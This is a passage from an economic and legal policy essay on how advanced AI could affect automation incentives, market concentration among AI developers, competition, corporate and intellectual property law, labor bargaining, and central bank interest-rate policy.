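α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per layoff, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. With k = 100, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms could agree to maximize their joint profits, they would stop at (s − ℓ) / k, or 35 percent. All of them would earn more, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

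A monopolist would stop automating at 35 percent because it would bear the whole loss, so in this model more competition makes the problem worse. A tax of $30 per automated task would make the seven firms stop at 35 percent too. A universal basic income would raise their sales but not change the gain from one more layoff, so they would automate just as much.

The model is weak evidence that firms would run out of customers. In its basic version, firms produce the same quantity of goods however many people they lay off, so the lost spending only lowers prices, which benefits buyers with other income. Owners' spending would also replace some of the lost sales, but it would hardly slow automation. With the numbers above, firms would still automate about 61 percent of tasks even if owners spent half their profits on the industry's products. If owners built data centers instead, other firms would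 get the orders. If they did neither, demand would fall short across the economy, which central banks try to correct. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to test it.

### How many companies could sell AI

If machines did most of the work, nearly every business would depend on the companies that supplied them. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why there might be few such suppliers. Developing a leading model costs a great deal upfront, while answering one more question costs very little. The same model can edit a letter or check computer code, so its developer can spread the upfront cost across customers with different needs, and the developer with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. The paper cites an estimate that spending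 on computing for leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years.

Suppose customers pay developers $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and keeping up with the leaders costs each developer $10 billion a year. The market can support ten developers. If that cost triples every year while the market doubles, then after three years each developer needs $270 billion and the $800 billion available can support only two. If the market also triples, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

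Newcomers also need chips and people. By one estimate, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors in early 2024. Skilled engineers prefer to work where computing power is plentiful and other skilled engineers already work, so a new company has to pay extra to attract them. The leading lab may also be able to use its models to develop new ones faster. Its lead would then keep growing, unless research got harder too quickly.

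OpenAI's early lead in AI models did not last. When Korinek and Vipra first wrote about the market in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Search engines and social networks also went through years of costly competition before a few companies won. But unlike a social network, ChatGPT does not become much more useful to each user as other people join.

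AI might also concentrate the industries that use it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could coordinate much more cheaply than employees, allowing one firm to compete in many industries, though a large firm does not necessarily have the power to raise prices. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), concentration depends on returns to scale. If doubling a very large firm's machines more than doubles its output, nearly all production ends up in one firm as the market grows. If output less than doubles, firms stay limited in size.

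### What competition law can reach

Competition law mainly blocks harmful mergers and punishes companies that abuse a dominant position. It does not stop a company from becoming dominant by making a better product.

Merger rules based on turnover can miss important deals. In 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have an EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year in total. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the deal would tie developers to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its purchase of Run:ai, another company below the threshold, and a court was due to rule in December 2026.

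Germany narrowed this gap in 2017 by allowing its competition authority to review deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, provided the target is active enough in Germany. A similar EU rule could cover Hugging Face, but perhaps not a takeover disguised as hiring. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid $650 million for a license.

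Cases over abuse of market dominance usually begin after the harm and can take years. The EU's Digital Markets Act instead imposes duties in advance on companies designated as "gatekeepers". In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the European Commission announced the first such designations for cloud computing on December 8. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026), argues that businesses do not rely on cloud services to reach consumers and that the EU should use its ordinary law on abuse of dominance. This objection is less persuasive for AI, because many developers rent computing power from cloud companies that sell competing models.

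Competition law could also prevent AI companies from slowing down together for safety. Users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as an attempt to keep out rivals (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Congress could instead exempt only agreements that a public authority had approved and published. This modest amendment would make it harder for companies to fix prices and claim they were acting for safety.

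### Access to AI

Korinek and Vipra discuss several ways to keep the market open. A business that has built its software around one model could switch more easily if every model accepted requests in the same format. Sharing data would help new developers but can conflict with privacy law. Making the leading lab share its research and its best tools would reduce its advantage but might spread dangerous capabilities.

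They also suggest borrowing from electricity regulation, under which similar customers pay the same price for similar service. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which was a small advantage at the time. If AI did most of a company's work, getting access later than a competitor could put the company out of business.

Governments can also provide computing power or models directly. The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing, and in 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. A public model could hold down prices without being the best. If it did a bookkeeper's work for $5 an hour, private companies could not charge much more for work of the same quality. But keeping it close to the best models could mean tripling its budget every year. A government that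 became the main supplier of AI would also have a monopolist's power over its customers.

More competition would also leave governments with fewer large profits to tax. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates that most of this effect comes from replacing a monopoly with a few competitors, and that going from ten firms to 25 makes little further difference. A government that opened the market to competition would therefore need other revenue to pay for a basic income.

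Amendments could fix the merger thresholds and require common formats. They would not be enough if one lab pulled far ahead through its own research, because there would be no merger to block and perhaps no abuse to punish. A regulator would have to permanently supervise its prices and which customers it serves. Regulators have done this for electricity and railways, but never for a company that could do the work of most other companies.

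### Directors who sign what machines decide

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human. Britain requires at least one human director. These rules give courts someone to fine, disqualify or imprison when a company breaks the law.

Korinek thinks some jurisdictions may relax these rules to increase efficiency, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. Even where the rules remain, a human board could become another "human veneer", approving everything an AI system recommends. The rule places little burden on companies because one person can sign for a company of any size, but for the same reason it guarantees little control. Lawmakers could strengthen it by requiring directors to explain major decisions in court without relying on the system that made them.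 This might slow companies down, so it would work best if competitors had to follow the same rule.

### AI systems as contractors and owners

Contract law already covers machines that make deals on someone's behalf. Under a 1999 model law that nearly all US states have adopted, two automated systems can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Amendments could settle harder questions, such as who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions, as long as a person or company is legally responsible for every agent.

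Some proposals would give AI systems rights. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might escape liability, and Parliament dropped the idea in 2020. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, gives a different reason for such rights. It argues that an AI system with its own goals would have more to gain from peaceful trade, and less from conflict with people, if it could own property and enforce contracts.

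That argument depends on people still having something the AI system would buy. It also barely accounts for how ownership accumulates. An AI system doesn't have to die, retire or support a family. If it invested $1 million at 5 percent a year and spent nothing, it would have about $131 million after a century. Many such owners could gradually reduce households' share of demand without breaking any law.

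The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow software to control a company with no human members. Someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge, and then leave. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would suit criminals, because the threat of prison can't deter software. A legislature could prevent this with a short amendment requiring every company to have human beings as its ultimate owners. But companies can choose where to incorporate, so a single permissive state or country could undermine the rule. Giving AI systems full property rights would be a much larger change, because tax, inheritance and bankruptcy law all assume that a person ultimately owns the assets.

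### Patents and copyright when invention is cheap

A patent lets an inventor recover the cost of developing a product by charging more than it costs to make. Korinek calls this artificial scarcity because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Suppose exclusive rights to an invention earn $100 million a year. The owner would need ten years to recover a development cost of $1 billion, but only about five weeks if AI cut that cost to $10 million. The patent would still last for up to 20 years.

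Some costs would fall much less. AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months or years before anyone knew whether it was safe. The United States already gives makers of genuinely new drugs five years of protection for their test data, even without a patent. Lawmakers could make more use of such protection, which rewards the expensive testing, and less use of long patents on ideas. If they abolished patents, companies might keep more inventions secret, since a patent requires its owner to publish how the invention works.

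American and British courts have ruled that only a human can be an inventor, but a person who contributes enough can still patent an invention developed with AI. The obviousness test, which bars patents on inventions that would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field, could matter more. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that if such a person would normally use an inventive machine, the test should take the machine into account. As machines improved, almost nothing would qualify for a patent, so judges could end most patenting without any new law.

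Copyright has a similar problem because it also rewards creators for work that machines might do for almost nothing. American courts have refused to protect works that AI systems made without a human author. Human writers and musicians could still use copyright to earn something from AI companies that train models on their work. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. But large developers can pay for access more easily than new ones, so stronger copyright could concentrate the AI market further.

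In principle, amending patent and copyright law would be enough, mainly by shortening the terms. But a World Trade Organization agreement requires members to offer patents that last at least 20 years, and the Berne Convention generally protects written works for at least 50 years after the author's death. Any country that wanted much shorter terms would have to renegotiate these agreements or break them.

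### Strikes, unions and board seats

A strike works because the employer loses money until the strikers return. If a machine can do the same job for less, the employer loses money only until the machine is running, and the strike may persuade it to install the machine sooner. A threat to quit is weaker for the same reason. Labor law can protect strikers from dismissal, but the employer still won't lose money from their absence once the machine is running.

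Unions therefore have the most to gain by bargaining while their members are still hard to replace. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model suggests they should ask for severance pay. In the example of the seven firms, severance pay of $20 for each $100 job lost would reduce automation from 65 to about 46 percent of tasks, because it makes every layoff less profitable. Profit sharing would reduce automation much less. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks, though the workers would be far richer. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, since each dollar given to workers would bring the firm only about 7 cents in extra sales.

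A firm that agreed to generous severance on its own could lose business to rivals that didn't. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary agreements between firms would not last, but some countries can make agreements compulsory. The French government regularly extends deals between unions and employers to every firm in an industry. Such an extension would not bind foreign competitors or new companies in other industries that never hired anyone.

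In Germany, employees elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, has the deciding vote. In most companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, they elect a third. A company that automated enough jobs could therefore fall below these thresholds and no longer need any directors elected by employees. The Bundestag could base the thresholds on revenue instead, but it would then have to decide who should elect the directors of a company with huge sales and 40 employees.

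Board seats for workers may also raise pay less than their supporters hope. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a German reform that stopped requiring newly founded stock corporations to give workers a third of board seats but kept the rule for older ones. They found that the seats had no measurable effect on wages or labor's share of the firm's income and, if anything, increased investment in equipment and buildings. Worker directors could still demand notice of automation plans and time to retrain people. But once a company had almost no employees, those seats would have to represent someone else, such as customers or the public, and changing whom a board answers to would require fundamental changes to company law.

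## Central banks when jobs no longer track the economy

If mass layoffs cut spending, central banks would try to restore it, mainly by lowering interest rates. Cheaper loans lead to more spending, and until now more spending has led to more jobs. If machines did most of the work, spending could recover without bringing the jobs back. The unemployment rate would also become a poorer guide to whether the economy needs more spending or less.

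### The employment mandate

In 1977 the US Congress directed the Federal Reserve, or Fed, to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed interprets stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year. It sets no numerical target for maximum employment, which it defines as the highest level of employment the economy can sustain while prices remain stable.

That definition of maximum employment would still work on paper after AGI. If inflation took off whenever more than half of the workforce had jobs, half would count as maximum employment, and the Fed would have met its employment mandate with the other half out of work. Probably few of the legislators who voted for that mandate intended this outcome.

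Other central banks put less weight on jobs. The EU treaties make price stability the primary objective of the European Central Bank, and British law requires the Bank of England to put it ahead of growth and employment. New Zealand's parliament gave the country's central bank an employment goal in 2018 and removed it in 2023. The bank still follows the job market for signs of coming inflation.

### How interest rates reach wages

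The Fed controls the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight, which influences what households and companies pay to borrow. A 30-year mortgage of $400,000 costs $2,398 a month at 6 percent and $2,661 at 7 percent. When rates go up, fewer people can afford a house, and builders take on fewer carpenters. Companies that borrow to expand also postpone hiring. With fewer vacancies, workers find it harder to win a raise by threatening to leave. Pay then grows more slowly, and so do prices, because pay is the largest cost for many companies. A rate cut has the opposite effects.

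The Phillips curve describes the link between unemployment and inflation. A simple version is

π = πᵉ − b(u − u*)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, u is the unemployment rate, and b measures how strongly unemployment affects inflation. The natural rate of unemployment, u*, is the rate at which inflation is steady. It is above zero because some people are always between jobs or lack the skills employers want. If b is 0.5, unemployment two points above u* brings inflation one point below what people expected.

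The natural rate of interest, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that keeps unemployment at u* and inflation steady. Fed officials often call it the neutral rate. It is high when companies want to invest a lot, because high rates are then needed to keep total spending within what the economy can produce, and low when people want to save a lot. Nobody can observe u* or r*, so economists infer them from how inflation, output and unemployment behaved in the past, which is a poor guide if the economy is changing quickly.

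If robots built houses, cheaper mortgages would still lead to more houses, but builders would rent more robots instead of hiring carpenters. Lower rates would also make robots cheaper to finance. A company that borrows $100,000 for a machine and repays the loan over five years pays about $25,000 a year at 8 percent and $22,500 at 4 percent. People who had lost their jobs would gain little from lower mortgage rates, because lenders rarely refinance a loan for someone without an income.

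The central bank could still fight inflation. Higher interest rates would discourage companies from building data centers and push down share prices, which would lead shareholders to spend less. But the bank would have much less influence over jobs.

### One rule, three interest rates

The economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for setting interest rates in 1993, and economists have since written versions that use unemployment. One of them is

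i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) − (u − u*)

where i is the central bank's interest rate. The sum r* + π is the rate that would neither stimulate nor slow the economy. The rule adds half a point for each point of inflation above 2 percent, and subtracts one point for each point of unemployment above the natural rate.

Suppose inflation is 2 percent and unemployment has risen to 8 percent, nearly double the US rate of 4.3 percent in early 2026. The right interest rate depends on why people are out of work.

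| What the central bank believes | u* | r* | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak spending caused the layoffs | 4 | 1 | −1 percent |
| Machines have permanently replaced the workers | 8 | 1 | 3 percent |
| Machines have replaced the workers, and heavy investment has raised r* | 8 | 3 | 5 percent |

Two central banks looking at the same inflation and unemployment figures could set very different interest rates. One that blamed weak spending would cut its rate to about zero and then look for other ways to stimulate the economy, since rates can't go far below zero while people can hold cash. One that believed workers were being permanently replaced amid an investment boom would set its rate at 5 percent.

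Central banks have misjudged spare capacity before. The economist Athanasios Orphanides reconstructed what Fed officials knew in the 1970s and found that they had missed a slowdown in productivity growth. They therefore saw spare capacity that did not exist and kept rates too low. Inflation passed 13 percent in 1980. In the late 1990s productivity growth sped up instead, and unemployment fell to about 4 percent while inflation stayed low. That was well below most estimates of u*, the lowest unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan had rightly resisted colleagues who wanted to raise rates sooner. People who expect AI to allow lower rates often cite his decision, but he was judging an economy in which higher productivity came with more jobs.

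AI makes the judgment harder because it adds to demand now, as companies build data centers and shareholders spend some of their gains, and may add to supply later. In July 2026 four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, warned that this uncertainty "increases the risk of policy miscalibration," as Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* reports. A central bank that overestimates the gains in supply will leave rates too low and cause inflation, while one that underestimates them may cause a recession.

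The unemployment rate can also miss job losses, because it counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 60 out of 100 adults have jobs and 5 are looking, unemployment is 5 out of 65, or 7.7 percent. If machines then replaced 10 of the workers, and those 10 and the 5 job seekers all gave up looking, unemployment would fall to zero. The rule would then set a higher interest rate than before, although fewer people had jobs.

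### Whether more spending would bring the jobs back

Economists use "slack" to mean workers and equipment that more spending would put to use. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026) warned in February that unemployment caused by AI might not be slack. She described an economy that keeps growing strongly while workers lose their jobs. Lower rates might then do little for those workers without also adding to inflation. Cook thought education and workforce programs could address the problem better.

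Another governor, Michael Barr (2026), had made a similar argument a week earlier in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* He distinguished cyclical unemployment, which comes and goes with the business cycle and which the Fed can reduce, from structural unemployment, which it can't. If AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of jobs, the natural rate of unemployment would rise. Barr acknowledged that policymakers might struggle to tell the two apart in real time, especially if only some parts of the job market changed permanently.

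Barr set out three scenarios for AI. The evidence so far best fits the first, in which companies adopt AI gradually and most displaced workers eventually find other jobs. In the second, a "jobless boom", AI agents and robots replace workers so quickly that layoffs soar, and over time a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable." In the third, progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or capital, and the danger is to the lenders who financed the data centers rather than to workers. Only the jobless boom would force a central bank to rethink what it can infer from employment.

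Growth would help to identify such a boom. Output normally falls in a recession, so 8 percent unemployment alongside rapid growth would suggest something other than a recession. But it would not prove that the unemployment was structural. If AI had raised the economy's capacity by 10 percent and output had grown by only 5 percent, spending would still be too low despite the boom, and that shortfall could explain some of the unemployment.

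Officials are also unsure about r*. Barr raised his estimate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity, and expects AI to push it up further because companies will borrow to invest and households that expect bigger paychecks will save less. He concluded that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lower rates. Cook agreed that r* may be higher now than before the pandemic, but thought it could fall later if more income went to well-off people, who spend less of it. Korinek expects households that fear for their jobs to save more, so the effect on saving depends on what people expect to happen to their wages.

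### When every firm automates

Monetary policy might sometimes do a lot to reduce unemployment caused by machines, though Barr and Cook suggest it can do little. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, shows that automation can itself cause a shortage of spending, which lower interest rates can cure.

In the model, workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists, the richest tenth of the population, own all the machines and save much of their income. Machines do a share J of all tasks, and capitalists receive the same share of income. J starts at 40 percent, and advances in AI raise it to 43 percent.

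Suppose the central bank does nothing and the real interest rate stays where it was. Workers' spending always equals workers' income, so capitalists' income has to equal what capitalists spend on consumption and new machines. At an unchanged interest rate, they have no reason to spend more in total, so their income stays the same. If they get a larger share of output but the same income, output must have fallen:

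Y(after) / Y(before) = 0.40 / 0.43 = 0.93

Output falls by 7 percent, even though the same technology could have raised it by 10 percent. Workers get a smaller share of a smaller economy, and their spending drops by about 12 percent.

No firm intends this, but each firm that automates takes income from other firms' customers, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of a single industry. Firms that have not automated lose sales. In this example, even a firm that automated would sell less unless automation cut its costs by more than about 7 percent. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity". Their model, unlike Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's, includes a central bank that can counter it.

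When the central bank in the model responds by setting whatever interest rate keeps everyone employed, the economy booms instead of slumping. Companies invest heavily in machines, and output rises towards its new, higher level. Workers' consumption falls at first, because their share of income shrinks before there are many new machines. Later it rises above where it started, because they get a slightly smaller share of a much larger output.

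### Inflation first, low rates later

An automation boom brings inflation in its early years. Firms need fewer workers, so they will keep everyone employed only if labor becomes cheaper. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars. If real pay has to fall by 3 percent and a worker on $30 an hour still gets $30, prices have to rise by about 3 percent. Higher productivity pushes prices down, but the machines take time to build, so inflation jumps at first and later drops slightly below target. To prevent the early inflation, a central bank would have to raise rates and put people out of work.

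The other difficulty is that the natural rate of interest rises while companies are investing, but later falls below its starting point because workers have a smaller share of income to spend. It may fall further than the central bank can cut its own rate. The economy then enters a "liquidity trap", with high unemployment and weak investment even at the lowest possible rate.

The trap is more likely when the real interest rate starts close to its lower limit. In the main version of the model, the real rate starts at 5.5 percent and never comes close to zero. To produce the trap, Fornaro and Wolf assume that safe bonds pay five percentage points less, so their real return starts at 0.5 percent, and that this return cannot fall below zero. A central bank that keeps inflation at 2 percent has more room, because cutting its nominal rate to zero would lower the real rate to about −2 percent. If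 Barr and Cook are right that r* has risen, the United States would also start further from the trap.

Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidizing employment, or taxing it less, to help the central bank. A subsidy makes workers cheaper for firms without cutting take-home pay, so it reduces inflation in the early years and supports spending later. But while the economy is at full employment, the extra spending forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which slows investment in machines. In the model, a tax on capitalists pays for the subsidy. A real government that cut payroll taxes would need another way to fund pensions, such as the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood favor.

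Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and they leave out the possibility that AI will speed up scientific discovery, which could raise investment and spending. Their model also assumes that the same number of people want to work however low the wage falls, which rules out the rise in the natural rate of unemployment that worries Barr. That assumption is reasonable when the labor share drops from 60 to 57 percent. But if a machine could do a bookkeeper's job for $4 an hour, full employment would require bookkeepers willing to work for $4, and many would refuse. A central bank could make up for the missing spending, but it could not raise the value of their work back to $30 an hour.

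### Rising rates in 2026

The Fed cut rates three times in a row at the end of 2025, then paused in January 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. By September it was raising them, and all its voting members supported a quarter-point increase, according to *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026). Inflation had reached 3.4 percent in August and had been above 2 percent for more than five and a half years. With inflation at 3.4 percent, r* at 1 percent and unemployment at its natural rate, the rule above gives an interest rate of 5.1 percent.

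The Federal Reserve's Cook expects higher productivity to reduce inflation modestly within a few years, but not soon enough to offset the price increases of late 2026. Some of those increases come from the rising cost of chips, computers and software. Cook would mostly ignore these because interest rates are "too blunt to target narrow sectors" (September speech, quoted in Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). The bigger worry is that data centers compete with the rest of the economy for builders and electricity.

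This inflation only superficially resembles the inflation Fornaro and Wolf describe in the early years. Theirs comes from pay that fails to fall after machines have replaced workers, and there is little sign of that yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Fed economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that prices have climbed for direct inputs to data centers, such as memory chips. It finds only small and somewhat mixed effects of AI on the job market and attributes the recent improvement in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

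In November, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly described a growth boom driven by technology, but noted that productivity growth was not yet close to what electrification had achieved (*Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, 2026). The next day, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson spoke about "productivity puzzles" (*Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions*, 2026).

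Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, has been more hopeful, arguing that AI could let the economy grow faster without inflation, which might allow lower rates. In a speech on November 16, he gave more attention to the risks. He outlined three scenarios and stressed that they were not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best one, workers and owners both gain, and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is strong but automation raises unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, share prices fall steeply because investments in AI earn less than people expected. AP (2026) noted that Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centers for worsening it and had signaled support for more rate increases.

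Warsh's middle scenario and Cook's warning have different implications for interest rates. If unemployment (u) is above the level consistent with full employment (u*), the rule calls for a cut. If AI has raised u* itself, as Barr thinks it might, the rule gives no reason to cut. Two officials could therefore agree on how many people AI had put out of work and still vote differently on whether to cut rates.

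A fall in share prices is a plausible scenario. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a fictional account of mass unemployment caused by AI, in which shares fell by 38 percent. Lenzu (2026) recounts in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* that the Dow Jones index dropped by more than 800 points in one session, before anything in the real economy had changed. The payments company Block added to the alarm by announcing large AI-related layoffs. The companies building data centers had also begun to borrow heavily, raising more than $100 billion between September and November 2025, so a fall in their shares could spread to banks and insurers.

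### The Fed's task force

Warsh has set up five task forces to review how the Fed works, including one on productivity and jobs. Each has three leaders, supported by Fed staff. Rugaber (2026), in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*, reports that the productivity group's leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. Their recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

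All three know the technology well and have ties to companies that sell it or invest in it. These ties matter because an optimistic productivity forecast supports lower interest rates, which would help AI companies pay for data centers. At the group's conference in San Francisco, Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic benefits (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). The Fed's rate-setting committee does not have to accept the group's advice, and its recent votes suggest that it is in no hurry to cut rates.

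Warsh also has Fed staff preparing for outcomes that range from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). Planning for several outcomes is sensible when nobody knows the natural rate of unemployment (u*) or the neutral interest rate (r*). But a plan for a jobless boom would help only if officials could recognize one, and the usual indicators may not distinguish it from other outcomes.

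### Better gauges

Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed and New York University, would leave central banks' objectives alone and change how they read the economy. Lenzu's starting point is a version of the Phillips curve that uses companies' costs instead of unemployment:

π = λ mc + β πᵉ

Here πᵉ is the inflation that firms expect next, and β is slightly less than one. The term mc is the gap between what it really costs firms to produce one more unit and what it would cost in normal conditions, while λ measures how much of that gap they pass on in their prices. The cost gap has two parts:

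mc = cost pressure − effective productivity

Economists usually use unemployment as a stand-in for the cost gap, because a shortage of workers raises pay. AI could change costs without changing unemployment. A hospital that installs an AI system may have to run its old records alongside the new ones for a year, which raises its costs without letting it treat more patients. If many organizations did this at once, inflation would rise even though unemployment was at its natural rate. Lenzu would therefore give more weight to wages, input prices and how quickly companies pass on their costs.

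Lenzu also warns that the Phillips curve could flatten. If AI lets firms produce more at little extra cost, spending can grow well beyond what the economy can sustain before inflation rises much. Bringing inflation down would then require a deeper recession. Fornaro and Wolf's model predicts a steeper curve, because the price of machines' services moves more freely than wages. Neither prediction is reliable enough to base policy on, which supports Lenzu's case for strategies that work tolerably well under several assumptions.

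One such strategy dates from 2002, when Orphanides and John Williams, now president of the New York Fed, proposed rules that need no estimate of u* or r*. A central bank would adjust its current rate according to inflation and the *change* in unemployment. This guards against a wrong estimate of the natural rates, but a bank following such a rule would treat a jobless boom like a recession. If machines pushed unemployment from 4 to 8 percent, the bank would cut rates and raise them again only after inflation had risen.

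The Fed already publishes a figure for how intensively factories, mines and utilities use their equipment, which could be a starting point for the measure of capital use that Korinek suggests. Adding data centers would be useful, but their figures would be hard to interpret, because an idle server may be waiting for customers or may be obsolete. Its owner can also halve the price of computing overnight to attract business, whereas employers seldom cut pay. If machines did most of the work and their prices adjusted this quickly, little equipment might stand idle. Central banks would then have fewer slumps to fight, because slow adjustment of pay and prices is a large part of why slumps last. Debts would still be fixed in dollars, though, so falling prices could bankrupt borrowers.

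### A different goal

Lenzu studies how companies adopt today's AI, while Korinek looks ahead to an economy that hardly needs workers. Better gauges may be enough as long as employment and output still move together. Fornaro and Wolf's equations show how that could change. With a fixed stock of machines, employment relative to full employment is

L / L* = (Y / Y*)^(1/(1 − J))

where Y* is the output the economy would produce at full employment, L*. If capital's share J is 40 percent, output 1 percent too low means about 1.7 percent fewer people working. If J is 95 percent, the same shortfall means about 18 percent fewer. This stretches the formula far beyond the small change it was written for, but the reason is simple: when people produce little of the output, losing many of them hardly reduces it. A central bank could then come very close to its goal for output while failing badly on jobs.

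Legislators could drop the employment mandate and tell central banks only to keep prices stable. But stable prices may not be the right goal if AI makes production much cheaper. To keep inflation at 2 percent while most goods were getting cheaper to produce, a central bank would have to stimulate spending heavily, which could also inflate share and house prices.

Some economists would instead have central banks target nominal GDP, the total value of output at current prices. If the target were 5 percent growth a year, output growth of 3 percent would mean 2 percent inflation. If AI raised output growth to 8 percent, prices would have to fall by about 3 percent a year. Scott Sumner and other supporters argue that the central bank could let prices fall and could tell whether it had met its target without guessing the natural rate of unemployment.

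Kevin Sheedy argued in 2014 that a steady path for nominal GDP also helps borrowers, because it keeps the total income from which people repay debts predictable. That argument assumes that borrowers' income grows along with everyone else's. If nominal GDP rose by 5 percent a year for ten years while the labor share halved, total wages would fall by about 19 percent in dollars while mortgage payments stayed the same. Many homeowners would default even though the central bank had met its target.

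A GDP target would be least suitable for an economy centered on AGI. GDP includes the data centers and power plants that companies build, so it could grow steadily while household spending shrank. A central bank could target household spending instead, but it has no tool that affects households without also affecting investment. If AI systems and people competed for the same land and power, the central bank would have to raise interest rates for both.

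### Money for households

A central bank that could no longer help people through the job market might send them money instead. In a 1969 essay, Milton Friedman imagined a helicopter dropping banknotes, and economists have taken the idea more seriously since interest rates reached zero in 2008. Sending people money would suit the liquidity trap that Fornaro and Wolf describe, in which workers have too little to spend and rates can't go lower.

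If the Fed gave $1,000 to each of about 270 million adults, it would create $270 billion, most of which would end up in banks' accounts at the Fed. The Fed pays interest on those accounts. At 4 percent, the interest would come to about $11 billion a year, roughly what the Treasury would pay to borrow the money for a short term, so taxpayers would bear much the same cost either way.

Payments that a central bank makes to manage spending would also make a poor basic income. The bank should pay more in a slump and nothing when inflation is high, so people who lived on the money would lose it just as prices were rising fastest. They would need a separate, steady income from a tax or a public fund, which the central bank could add to when spending was weak.

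Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, proposed in 2019 that the government automatically send money to households once the three-month average unemployment rate had risen half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That would be faster than waiting for Congress to vote in a recession. But the formula would trigger payments only while unemployment was rising. If AI kept unemployment steady at 8 percent, the government would have to either stop the payments or continue them permanently, and the formula provides no way to decide which would be right. A trigger based on households' total income might work better, since it would respond to falling pay as well as lost jobs.

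### Who decides

Governments made central banks independent partly because politicians were tempted to stimulate the economy before elections, even though inflation would follow. Federal Reserve governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law lets the president remove them only for cause. President Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, but she was still voting on interest rates more than a year later.

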